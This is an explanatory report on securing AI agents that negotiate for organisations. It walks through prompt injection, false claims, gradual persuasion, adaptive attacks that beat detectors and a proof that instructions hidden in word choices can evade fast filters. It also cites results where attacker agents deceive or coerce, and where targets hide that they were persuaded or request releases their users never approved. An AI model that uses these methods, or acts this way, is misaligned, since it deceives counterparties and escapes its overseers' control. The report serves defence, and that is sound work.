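Suppose a hostile laboratory wants the clinic's agent to accept the old cipher. It could try prompt injection by sending a description of its server with a passage that appears to come from the clinic's own IT staff and withdraws the encryption requirement. The agent needs the document only for information, but it may follow the passage as an instruction. An outsider could also plant such a passage in a file that an innocent laboratory passes on.

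A false claim changes what an agent believes without changing its instructions. The laboratory's agent might say that the clinic's director has approved the old cipher, that the offer expires within the hour, or that the two agents settled the matter in an earlier session. If the clinic's policy lets the director grant exceptions, the clinic's agent could follow the policy faithfully and still accept the cipher, because it wrongly believes the director approved it.

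An agent can persuade another to weaken a policy without disguising its messages or lying. The laboratory might ask for each patient's year of birth because the disease progresses with age, then for the postcode district because air pollution matters, and later for the date of diagnosis. Each request has a sensible reason, but together the fields could identify many patients whose names the clinic has removed. An agent that compares each request only with the last agreed position sees only small changes, so it has to compare the whole package with the original policy to notice the problem.

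Attackers can combine these methods. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) describes simulated attackers that first build trust, then introduce their topic and increase the pressure. Some versions also include injected instructions in the conversation.

In *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) recommends treating these as three separate questions: who sent a message, what evidence supports it, and whether the recipient has permission to take the requested action. A laboratory with a verified identity and a genuine audit report still has no power to relax the clinic's encryption rule.

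### When the other agent is the attacker

*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tested an assistant that plans a trip, a house purchase or insurance cover for its user. The assistant can read the user's emails, calendar and financial records, and act through tools such as email. It talks over several turns with a service provider's agent, which offers real options but also carries out one of 864 attacks. Of these, 611 are meant to extract private details, and 253 are meant to get the assistant to do something the user doesn't want, such as cancelling an appointment or buying an unnecessary upgrade. Each attack comes with a plausible reason connected to the task. The table shows the results for travel planning.

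| Model | Gave away private details | Took the unwanted action | Share of plan completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 33% | 2% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 4% | 94% |
| o3-mini | 53% | 18% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28% | 19% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 33% | 90% |
| Grok 3 | 68% | 43% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 55% | 95% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 completed almost the same share of the plan, but Claude Sonnet 4 took unwanted actions far less often, so an agent can resist this kind of manipulation and still be useful. Claude Haiku 3.5's 2% rate of unwanted actions is less impressive because the model left more than a third of the plan undone.

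Every model revealed private details more often than it took an unwanted action. The models had the most trouble with details that the provider needed only in a less precise form. In the insurance and property scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 revealed too much in over 90% of such cases. The clinic's agent would face the same difficulty if the laboratory asked for patients' ages and should receive only age bands, because the same file would contain their birth dates.

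The attacks tended to come on the second or third turn, once the agents were cooperating, and often cited standard procedure. The assistants had no trusted source for checking these claims, though a real clinic could provide one. The models are also old now.

Experiments with newer models still find substantial influence between agents. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had one agent ask another to approve something that the second agent's written rules gave it grounds to reject. In one scenario, an operations agent sought approval for a proposal from a compliance agent, which checked it against a policy based on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. In another, two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. Six models played the attacker, with instructions to persuade, deceive or coerce. The targets were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 mini.

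| Attacker's instructions | Rise in approvals (percentage points) | Attacker got its preferred meeting time | No meeting arranged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 19 | 36% | 35% |
| Deceive | 31 | 70% | 13% |
| Coerce | 6 | 54% | 45% |

An agent instructed to negotiate fairly got its preferred time in only 3% of cases. Approvals rose partly because an attacker could try again after a rejection, whereas the comparison runs ended at the target's first decision. Many of the failed negotiations involved Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to offer a compromise time that the attacker turned down.

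Threats were easy to recognise. When a target rejected a request after a threat, it named the threat 80% of the time and nearly always added that the threat did not affect its decision. Refusals by the attackers also contributed to the small effect of coercion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined to coerce in 95% of its runs.

Lies were harder to recognise. In the GDPR scenario, deceptive attackers won approval in 48% of the runs in which they made a false claim and 16% of those in which they didn't. Attackers told to persuade without fabricating anything still made false claims in 57% of the approval scenarios. A laboratory might therefore deploy a deceptive agent without meaning to.

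No one could tell whether some of the statements were true. In a code-review scenario, attackers described how the software would run, such as which traffic could reach it, although they had no way of knowing. The targets then repeated these descriptions as facts. The laboratory's agent could likewise claim that no outsider can reach its old server. The clinic's agent may then repeat the claim in its own summary as a reason to accept the cipher, unless it keeps a record of what it has verified.

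Boots looked more closely at appeals to an earlier agreement. An agent had agreed to prepare a cited brief, and another agent later urged it to release the brief without the user's approval. The first agent requested the release in 26 of 60 cases, and in 58 of 60 when the other agent also cited the earlier agreement, although that agreement said nothing about releasing anything.

This effect may not come from feeling bound by a promise, because the agent also requested the release in all 60 cases with no earlier agreement. The agreement included a promise to check the evidence carefully, so it may have made the agent more cautious until the appeal undid that caution. A claim of authority made no measurable difference, but it could not have increased these requests because the agent already requested the unapproved release every time without it. Boots tested only one small model, Qwen3-4B,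 with its reasoning mode off, and larger models may behave differently.

Manipulation can also begin before the agents exchange messages. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes Microsoft's simulated market, where customers' agents chose between restaurants or contractors. Some businesses put fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or injected instructions into their public descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was virtually unaffected. Injected instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the manipulator. The small models also paid more to businesses with fake credentials or reviews. If the clinic's agent finds laboratories through a directory, each laboratory can use its entry to try to influence the agent before they negotiate.

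### Training, detectors and warnings

Developers have mostly tried to make free text safer without giving it up. They use examples of injected instructions to train models to ignore them. They also add separate classifiers that look for suspicious text before the agent reads it, and they put warnings in the prompt to treat outside text as information, not orders. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* describes a combination of training, classifiers, security reminders and requests for the user's confirmation. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that training had made Gemini much better at ignoring injected instructions with little effect on its normal work, but that no model is completely immune. Its stated aim was to make attacks harder and more expensive.

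Early tests made these defences look better than they were. AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, used fixed attacks, and the leading models had learned to resist nearly all of them by the second half of 2025. Real attackers revise their messages when an attack fails. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) showed that attackers who revise their messages this way could bypass twelve published defences with success rates above 90%.

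*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measures the same gap on Qwen3-4B. Averaged over several defences, the most effective fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the most effective adaptive one 41.8%. The paper attributes the difference partly to detectors that judge each piece of text separately, without checking whether the agent is still working on its user's task. Training also leaves gaps where the examples don't cover an attack strategy. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) concludes that a detector that scores 10% better on a fixed benchmark is usually no harder for an adaptive attacker to evade.

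Manipulation is especially hard to detect in a negotiation. An injected instruction looks odd in an offer, but "our director has approved this" reads the same whether or not it is true, and a request for the year of birth is normal. A detector strict enough to stop such messages would also block so many legitimate ones that the negotiation could not continue.

The target's messages may not show the other agent's influence either. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports experiments in which persuaded agents rarely said their position had shifted, although separate questions revealed that it had. The clinic could use this method by occasionally asking its agent, outside the conversation, which terms it would accept, and comparing the answers with the policy.

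Boots found that an agent under attack made unauthorised requests in 47.5% of cases, and in 76.3% when it could also see where each report had come from. The rate fell to 15% when the agent was told to check both the evidence and the permission for each action and was given trusted results from an evidence check. The loss on legitimate tasks stayed within the five-point margin that Boots had set in advance. The experiment can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the trusted results, but the clinic could give its agent both.

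Training may also help against persuasion. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to mislead a group during debates, then trained the other agents on records of its attacks. This largely removed the effect of that attack and of the strongest earlier one. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model trained to bargain, with rewards based on the prices it achieved. The model kept getting good deals from hostile counterparties, while general-purpose reasoning models often did badly against them. Both results come from narrow games, and an attacker trained against the improved agents might find new weaknesses.

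Agents' resistance to prompt injection has improved since 2025. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which people attacked agents in 41 scenarios. Fewer than 1% of the attacks collected there now succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But the competition allowed only a single turn, so it didn't test gradual manipulation over several messages, which a negotiation makes possible.

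A harder test gives less reason for confidence. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind let AI attackers try up to 320 messages in each of 100 scenarios. The attackers tried to make the target model take a specific harmless action unrelated to its task. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model withstood the strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon.

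| Model under attack | Withstood 150 attempts | Withstood all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's external defences for the Gemini models, so a finished product should do better. A model may also be more likely to take a harmless action than a dangerous one. That difference is unlikely to protect the clinic, because adding 30 days to a retention period also looks harmless.

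The clinic's agent could end the talks after a few suspicious messages, so a laboratory would never get 320 attempts in one conversation. But a laboratory that knew which model the clinic used could test messages on its own copy and send only one that worked.

### A theoretical limit on filters

Improving detectors may not be enough to stop manipulation. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some language models, no fast filter can separate harmful prompts from innocent ones. Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take at least a set amount of work to solve.

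1. The attacker multiplies two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and picks a number *r*. The solution to the puzzle is the remainder when *r*^(2^*t*) is divided by *n*. Somebody who doesn't know the primes has to square *r* and take the remainder *t* times in a row, as far as anyone knows. The attacker can first replace 2^*t* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), which makes the calculation short.
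2. The attacker encrypts a harmful instruction with the solution as the key. To anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, the puzzle and the encrypted instruction look like random digits.
3. The attacker hides these digits in an innocent message. A language model that writes text keeps choosing at random between plausible words, such as "records" and "files". Here the digits make the choices, and the message looks just like any other.
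4. The receiving model reads the digits back from the choice of words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and obeys it.

In an example with tiny numbers, *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, so *n* = 77. The attacker divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates 2^4 = 16. Anyone else has to square 2 ten times modulo 77, which gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. With a large enough *t*, the model has time to finish the squaring, but a filter that runs for much less time doesn't.

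The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe and that innocent messages vary enough to hide the digits. It also assumes that the filter is much faster than the model and cannot look inside it. Ball and colleagues consider this realistic, because anyone with a trustworthy filter as capable as the model could use the filter instead. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, slower filters also fail.

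The weakest point of the proof is its last step, which needs a model that decodes hidden messages and follows them. Ball and colleagues admit that such a model is contrived, but argue that flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them, and mention the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. The proof is most relevant to a clinic that gets its model from a supplier it has reason to distrust. It doesn't show that any current model behaves this way, or how many ordinary injections a good filter would miss.

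Ball and colleagues have a similar result for filters that check a model's output, but it applies only when harm is hard to recognise. They note that such a filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. It is easy to check whether a draft policy permits the old cipher, so the result doesn't apply to the short program that tests drafts against the clinic's hard limits. It is much harder to write a program that detects when a combination of individually acceptable fields identifies a patient.

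Experiments support the use of simple output checks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine set-ups in which a model had secrets to protect. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The filter's task was probably easy, since a program can search an answer for a known secret.

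### Stronger models and human negotiators

More capable models don't always resist manipulation better. They seem to within the Gemini family, where the share of scenarios withstood rose from 1% to 66% over four models. But *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks, reports success rates of 26.3% against GPT-5, 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano. Attacks on a small model may sometimes fail only because it can't carry out the injected task. The companies' training priorities probably matter as much as general ability.

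Attackers also get stronger models. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts in 73% of scenarios when the attacker was a copy of itself, but in only 34% when the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon. A clinic that keeps last year's model would become less safe as its counterparties upgrade.

Another reply is that people negotiate in prose all the time, even though some of the messages they receive are fraudulent. Organisations cope partly by limiting what one employee can do based on a message. A large payment may need a second signature, and Boots cites FBI advice to verify sensitive requests through a second channel. These practices also suit agents. If the laboratory says that the clinic's director has approved an exception, the agent can look for the approval in a record that the laboratory can't edit, or ask the director.

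The comparison is weaker when it comes to the reader. Someone who reads a supplier's letter telling them to ignore their manager still knows that the supplier wrote it, whereas a model can lose track of this. A fraudster can also rehearse hundreds of times on a widely available model, which isn't possible with an exact copy of a purchasing manager, and a message that works may then work on every clinic that uses the same model. But agents don't get tired or embarrassed, and nobody in these experiments tried the same attacks on people, so an agent might still do better than a busy employee.

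The human precedent supports letting the clinic's agent discuss terms in prose, but not letting it decide alone what counts as an approved exception. The clinic should store the list of hard limits outside the conversation, where the agent can read it but can't change it, whatever the laboratory writes.

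## Agent protocols and restricted message formats

Storing the hard limits outside the conversation stops the laboratory from changing them, but the clinic's agent still reads the laboratory's messages. The clinic can also restrict which messages reach its agent and what form they take. Engineers have built several protocols for messages between agents, and most protect a message's delivery much better than its meaning.

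### What encryption and signatures leave open

When the laboratory's agent sends an offer, encryption keeps outsiders from reading or altering it on the way, and a digital signature shows who sent it. A shared format lets the clinic's software split the offer into parts it can process. Both sides also have to understand the terms the same way, which none of these measures ensures.

Suppose the laboratory promises to delete any copies after 60 days, in a message that is encrypted, validly signed and correctly formatted. The promise may still be false, or it may cover the working folder but not the backups. The message may also contain an injected instruction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, warns that authentication establishes where a message came from, not whether it is safe or correct.

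*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 agent protocols and found that most handle transport and format well but have few built-in ways for agents to ask for clarification or confirm what was meant. For example, a human travel agent asked to book a flight to Springfield will ask which Springfield. The protocols deliver and parse the same request correctly, but developers usually have to add the means to ask that question themselves, often in the agent's prompt. The word "deleted" is ambiguous in the same way in the clinic's case.

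Encryption also protects a message only up to the machine that decrypts it. Wibowo and Polyzos (2026), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, point out that ordinary web encryption often ends at a gateway, whose operator can then read the message before forwarding it. End-to-end encryption between the agents prevents this, although an observer can still see when and how much they write.

### Three current protocols

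Agent2Agent (A2A) has the most industry support of the protocols discussed here. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations back it. Google released A2A in April 2025 and soon gave it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. The first stable version, 1.0, appeared in March 2026. In August, the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) show that a connector released in November still used version 1.0.0.

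An open-source community develops the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) for agents that have no prior relationship. *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (Chang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. Ecma International, the body that standardises JavaScript, published the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP) as ECMA-430 in December 2025. *The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents* (Xing, Topaloglu and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind it.

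| | A2A | ANP | NLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | Ordinary web connections | End-to-end encryption between agents | Web connections or a message queue |
| Identity | Web logins and signed agent cards | Identifiers that need no central authority | Authentication tokens, with rules set by a security profile |
| Format | Text, files, links or structured data | Structured or natural-language interfaces | A small envelope, mostly around natural language |
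| Meaning | Left to the agents | Agents can negotiate a format | Each side's model interprets the text |

An A2A agent publishes an agent card, a file at a fixed web address that describes what the agent does and how to reach it. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that messages consist of parts, each holding text, raw bytes, a link or structured data. The clinic can therefore send its offer as structured data, but A2A itself doesn't stop the laboratory from replying in prose.

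An attacker can also exploit the card itself, by copying a trusted laboratory's card and changing only the address, or by injecting instructions into the description, which the clinic's agent then reads. Version 1.0 specifies how to sign a card so that the recipient can detect any alteration. The Agentic AI Foundation describes this as identity verification. Ghumare says more cautiously that the signature proves nobody has changed the card since the key holder signed it, and that the clinic must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. A hostile laboratory can use its own valid key to sign a card containing injected instructions.

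Wibowo and Polyzos warn that A2A's access tokens, which let one agent use another's services, can remain valid for days and may open more data than intended. A token that the laboratory received for negotiating could then also let it read records. Version 1.0 of A2A is stricter about approvals during a task. An agent can pause until somebody authorises the next step, and must not assume that the authorisation covers later messages. The clinic could use such a pause to ask its director about a supposed exception. The specification recommends sending credentials through a separate channel, because every agent in a chain could read credentials sent with the messages.

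ANP puts more emphasis on identity. *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026) describes how an agent uses another agent's readable name or identifier to look up a document containing that agent's public keys and addresses. It checks the document, reads a description of the other agent's services and then contacts that agent. From this, the clinic learns which key belongs to which identifier, but not whether the key's owner runs a careful laboratory. To judge that, it would still need credentials such as an ethics approval.

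NLIP's message format is deliberately loose. A message has three required fields: content, format and subformat. An offer of 60 days might have the text of the offer as its content, "text" as its format and "English" as its subformat. Each side's language model translates the text into whatever its own software uses, so the clinic and the laboratory can change their databases without breaking the connection. But the translation can lose or change meaning, which Xing and colleagues call semantic drift. They recommend attaching labels, structured submessages and references to agreed definitions, and checking the result against local rules.

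Every NLIP message has the same envelope, so a clinic can check all of them at one point, whichever software its agents use. The standard also offers three security profiles, from basic to strict. However, a checkpoint for prose messages needs a way to detect manipulation, and attackers have often evaded such detectors by adapting their messages.

### Opening a session only when both sides allow it

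The clinic can avoid many unwanted messages by refusing the conversation. In *MAGIQ*, Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues (2026) present a system in which two agents can talk only if both owners have permitted it. They argue that encrypted connections alone are not enough, because they operate at a lower level than the tasks and partners an owner thinks about.

1. The clinic and the laboratory register their agents with a service called the Provider. Each specifies which agents its own agent may contact, which may contact it, and how many sessions it may have with them.
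2. The laboratory's agent asks to contact the clinic's. The Provider checks both contact policies and the number of sessions left. If either policy forbids the contact, the laboratory doesn't receive the signed information it needs to connect.
3. The agents exchange limits on the number of messages and the length of the session. The smaller message limit applies. If both agents are honest, so does the shorter time limit, and if only one is, its own time limit applies.
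4. Each message carries a token that counts against the sender's limit.

The tokens come from a one-way function *H*, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose the clinic allows its agent three messages. The software picks a secret *s*₀ and calculates *s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀), *s*₂ = *H*(*s*₁) and *s*₃ = *H*(*s*₂). The clinic signs *s*₃ together with the number 3, and the laboratory receives both. The agent's first message reveals *s*₂, and the laboratory checks that *H*(*s*₂) = *s*₃. The second reveals *s*₁ and the third *s*₀. No token is left for a fourth message, so an honest laboratory would reject that message even if an attacker had taken over the clinic's agent.

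Such limits would hinder the repeated probing described earlier. A laboratory that needs seven yes-or-no checks to find the clinic's retention limit can't finish with three messages, and an attacker who needs 150 attempts to find a working injection would have to search for one elsewhere. An attacker might try to get around the limits by running many copies of one agent under different names, but the Provider would reject any name the clinic hasn't listed.

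The contact list also makes MAGIQ less suitable for agents that have just met online, because someone has to approve the contact first. Both sides must trust the Provider to follow the rules, and the Provider learns who is talking to whom. A permitted laboratory can still send a misleading message within its limit.

### Downgrade attacks

Once a session can open, the two sides have to agree on how to protect it. Computers have done this for encrypted web connections for decades, using Transport Layer Security (TLS), and attackers have repeatedly interfered with these negotiations.

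*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) describes the Logjam attack, which exploited a weakness left over from American export rules of the 1990s. Many servers still supported a deliberately weak way of agreeing on a key, based on 512-bit numbers. A browser would never ask for it, but an attacker between the browser and the server could.

1. The browser sent a list of strong methods. The attacker replaced it with a request for the weak one.
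2. The server answered with 512-bit numbers and signed them. Its signature covered the numbers but not the name of the method, so the attacker could relabel the answer as a strong method. The browser saw a valid signature and continued.
3. The two sides then compared a checksum of the whole exchange, which should have exposed the changes. But the key for the checksum came from the weak method. The attacker worked out the key and forged the checksum.

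TLS 1.3, released in 2018, repaired the flaw by having the server sign the whole exchange up to that point, including the browser's list, with its long-term key. If an attacker alters the list, the signature no longer matches what the browser sent. Browser makers also changed their browsers to reject keys that are too short, whatever the server proposes.

Agents particularly need the floor because the party they are negotiating with may be the attacker. A signature over the whole exchange proves that nobody tampered with the laboratory's proposal to use the old cipher, but it doesn't make the cipher safer. The clinic's software has to refuse the cipher regardless of who proposes it and why. The floor must also be easy to raise, since the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reports that the two companies found weaknesses in some of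 the cryptography that protects the internet.

The same weakness appears when agents negotiate the format of their messages. Wibowo and Polyzos warn that a hostile agent could persuade another to switch from structured data to free text by claiming compatibility problems. The connection would remain equally well encrypted, but the hostile agent could now send injected instructions and persuasive arguments. They add that nobody has yet explored how to enforce minimum security standards while agents negotiate these choices themselves, and that agents might give up safeguards to reach agreement.

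Suppose the laboratory's agent reports that its software can't read the clinic's offer format and suggests continuing in English. If the clinic's agent has been told to be helpful, it will probably agree. The clinic should therefore keep a list of acceptable formats alongside its hard limits, and have an ordinary program end the session if the laboratory can't use any of those formats.

A2A handles versions in roughly this way. An agent lists the versions and connection types it supports, and a client that can use none of them gets an error instead of an improvised substitute. But a request that doesn't state a version counts as version 0.3, so an agent that still accepts 0.3 for compatibility may use it by default. Setting a minimum version also wouldn't keep out prose, because version 1.0 allows text in any message, so the clinic has to block text parts itself.

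### Typed offers

Fixing a message's type and fields in advance is the strictest way to limit what it can mean. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) designed such a format for bargaining over the A2A protocol in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*. An offer must contain the task's reference number, the turn number, a value for each issue and the turn by which the negotiation ends. An acceptance must name the offer it accepts, and a rejection must contain a reason code. Turn numbers must rise by one, and nobody can change the deadline after the negotiation starts.

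This message format prevents some kinds of manipulation. The laboratory can't announce that its offer expires in ten minutes, because the deadline is already fixed. It also can't cite an agreement from an earlier session, because the messages have no field for one.

Consider how the clinic's agent might make an offer in prose: "We could keep the reduced records for 60 days instead of 30, so that your second team can replicate the result. If they finish early, please tell us and we will delete the extract then. If many patients withdraw their consent, we would have to discuss this again." As a typed message, it might look like this:

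| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Type | Offer |
| Turn | 5 |
| Last turn | 8 |
| Place of access | Clinic's machines |
| Encryption | Clinic's current list |
| Records | Reduced |
| Retention in days | 60 |
| Deletion covers | Working copies and backups |

The typed offer omits the clinic's reason for moving to 60 days, the early deletion, and the promise to talk again if patients withdraw. The laboratory might have learned from the reason that a faster replication could get it something else. The other two omissions change the deal itself. But the typed offer does specify whether deletion includes backups, which the prose version left open.

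The designers could add a field for deletion "after 60 days or when the replication ends, whichever comes first". They would then need another field for withdrawn consent, and both sides would have to update their software each time a field was added. A notes field would be easier, but the laboratory could fill it with anything it would otherwise have put in an email. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that input can pass every format check and still contain hostile instructions.

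Without a notes field, there is very little room for an attack. If the place of access and the encryption are fixed, the laboratory can choose among three levels of record detail, 90 retention periods and two kinds of deletion. That makes 540 possible offers, so an offer conveys about 9 bits of information, roughly one typed character, which is too little for an instruction to ignore the encryption rule.

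Agents can still use the fields to lie or propose bad deals. A laboratory can enter "current" for encryption while using an old cipher. It can also ask for one more patient detail in each offer until the combined details identify people, if the format lists those details as valid choices. A typed format makes it easier for a program to inspect this sequence of offers, but someone has to write a rule that considers the fields together.

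### Converting prose and separating the planner

A counterparty may be unable or unwilling to use the clinic's format. For such cases, *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi et al., 2025) places a converter between the agents to translate free text into a closed format designed for the task. If the laboratory sent three paragraphs about its server, its director and its need for 90 days, the converter would pass on only "retention: 90", and the agent that makes the decisions would never see the arguments.

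If the converter is a language model, the laboratory can try to manipulate it. An injected instruction might make the converter enter 60 when the laboratory asked for 90, but the converter has no field in which to pass the instruction on, and an ordinary program can reject values outside the permitted range. A harder problem is that the converter may omit something important, such as a condition attached to the offer. The clinic could then accept 60 days without learning that the laboratory expected a fee in return. The clinic's software should send the typed version back for the laboratory to confirm before committing to it.

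*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* advises rejecting input that fails an explicit test instead of trying to clean it up. This advice favours typed messages over a converter wherever the other side can produce typed messages.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, separates the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text. For the clinic, it could work as follows:

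1. A planning model sees only the clinic's instructions. It writes a short program that reads the laboratory's offer, extracts the retention period and the record detail, accepts if both are within the clinic's limits, and otherwise makes a counteroffer.
2. A second model reads the offer and returns the requested values. It can't send messages or use any tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It keeps track of which values came from the laboratory and checks each action against the clinic's policy.

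An injected instruction can't add a step to the program, but it can corrupt a value, for instance by making the second model return 60 days when the offer contains 90. The clinic's acceptance should therefore restate the terms it accepts instead of just agreeing to the laboratory's text.

The interpreter also labels data with its source, information that language models lose when they blend their inputs. This works best when the second model reads one party's text at a time. If it reads a clinic file and a laboratory offer together, the interpreter has to label the answer with both sources. After several such steps, almost every value may carry every label, which would make the labels useless for decisions.

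CaMeL is difficult to use for negotiations mainly because the plan must be written in advance. It suits tasks whose steps are clear from the request, such as finding an invoice and paying it. In a negotiation, the laboratory may propose something nobody expected, such as sending a researcher to work at the clinic. The planning model can't write a step for that proposal without reading it, and reading it would expose the model to text that CaMeL is designed to keep from it. The program could instead refer unexpected terms to the clinic's staff, which is safe but loses some of the speed the clinic wanted from using agents.

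### Checking each offer before it leaves

The clinic can check what an agent sends, whatever the agent reads. Albayaydh and Zhao put a program between the agents that checks every message against the negotiation's rules. If a message breaks a firm rule, the program returns it to the sender with an error. If a message is valid but looks like a mistake, such as an offer that is worse for the sender than its previous one, the program marks it and lets it through.

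Their rules cover the order and form of the bargaining, but the clinic could add its own hard limits. It would have to check those limits on its own side, since a shared program would need a copy of them and the clinic may not want to reveal them. The check would stop an offer with the old cipher whether the agent had made a mistake, believed a false claim or followed an injected instruction. It couldn't stop an offer that breaks a limit the clinic forgot to write down.

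Albayaydh and Zhao tested the format and the checks on two small models from Meta. The agents divided two goods, 100 units of each. One agent valued the first good twice as much as the second, and the other had the opposite preference. The best deal gives each agent all of the good it prefers, for a combined value of 400. Splitting both goods equally gives 300, or 0.75 of the maximum. The table shows the results of 30 negotiations per model and condition, with the average share of the maximum among completed deals and its standard deviation in brackets.

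| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B: deals | Llama 3.1 8B: value | Llama 4 Scout: deals | Llama 4 Scout: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 90% | 0.753 (0.102) | 93% | 0.761 (0.093) |
| Typed messages | 100% | 0.758 (0.152) | 100% | 0.835 (0.066) |
| Typed and checked | 100% | 0.782 (0.083) | 100% | 0.828 (0.058) |

In free conversation, both models did about as well as if they had split everything equally. Typed messages noticeably improved Llama 4 Scout's deals but barely improved Llama 3.1's. Adding the checks made the results more consistent, especially for the weaker model, but had little effect on the average. With 30 negotiations per condition, small differences could be due to chance.

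The lower number of deals in free conversation is partly a measurement error. When Albayaydh and Zhao read Llama 3.1's three failed negotiations, they found that two had ended in clear agreement. One agent had confirmed "the agreed-upon allocation" without using the word ACCEPT, which the scoring program searched for. In the third, an agent had added ACCEPT to its own counteroffer. The true rate of agreement was therefore about 97%. A clinic's software could make the same kind of mistake when reading prose, either missing an agreement or finding one where there was none.

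A fixed format doesn't make agents honest or rational. In a second experiment, Albayaydh and Zhao ran an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so nobody can gain by misstating what the item is worth to them. Llama 4 Scout bid its true value of 90 in all 30 auctions. Llama 3.1 did so only once, with bids ranging from 75 to 100. The right bidder won every time, so the clinic wouldn't have noticed the difference from the outcomes.

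In a third experiment, three agents using a strict message format had to agree on exactly the same division of five tasks within six rounds. They succeeded in 1 of 24 attempts. Because of a programming error, every version of the experiment used the strict format, so the failures may come from the format, the difficulty of the task or the weakness of the model. The clinic, the laboratory and the insurer would need a less strict method, perhaps one where one party writes a draft and the others accept or reject it.

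None of these experiments included an attacker, so they measure how much typed messages reduce performance but not how much they improve safety. The loss seems small when the terms are known in advance. In Liang and Xu's supply-contract negotiations, which used stronger models, agents also lost little when they could send only numbers. Evidence for the security benefit is less direct. The best comes from the earlier tests in which a filter written in ordinary code protected secrets that the models had failed to protect.

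### Free text or fixed formats

There is a strong practical argument for free text. Xing and colleagues point out that fixed formats become brittle when many organisations develop their agents independently, because even a modest change on one side can break the connection. In the 1990s and early 2000s, researchers created KQML and FIPA-ACL so that agents could formally express requests, beliefs and commitments. Yuan and colleagues recount that these languages had rich and precise meanings but relied on handmade vocabularies, and proved too rigid for open settings. Language models can work without such a vocabulary. They can discuss withdrawn consent even if no designer thought of it, and they can exchange messages with a laboratory that is unfamiliar with the clinic's format.

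The contrary view is that free text only appears to solve the problem of meaning, because two agents can exchange fluent messages about deletion and still have different things in mind. Chopra, in *Norms and declarative protocols ↦ Multiagentic AI*, calls formal protocols flexible and natural language ambiguous. A formal protocol can be flexible because it can specify which messages depend on which and leave the order otherwise open. Chopra also associates formal protocols with hard guardrails and natural language with soft ones. For example, a program can guarantee that no offer includes the old cipher, whereas a prompt can only make such an offer less likely.

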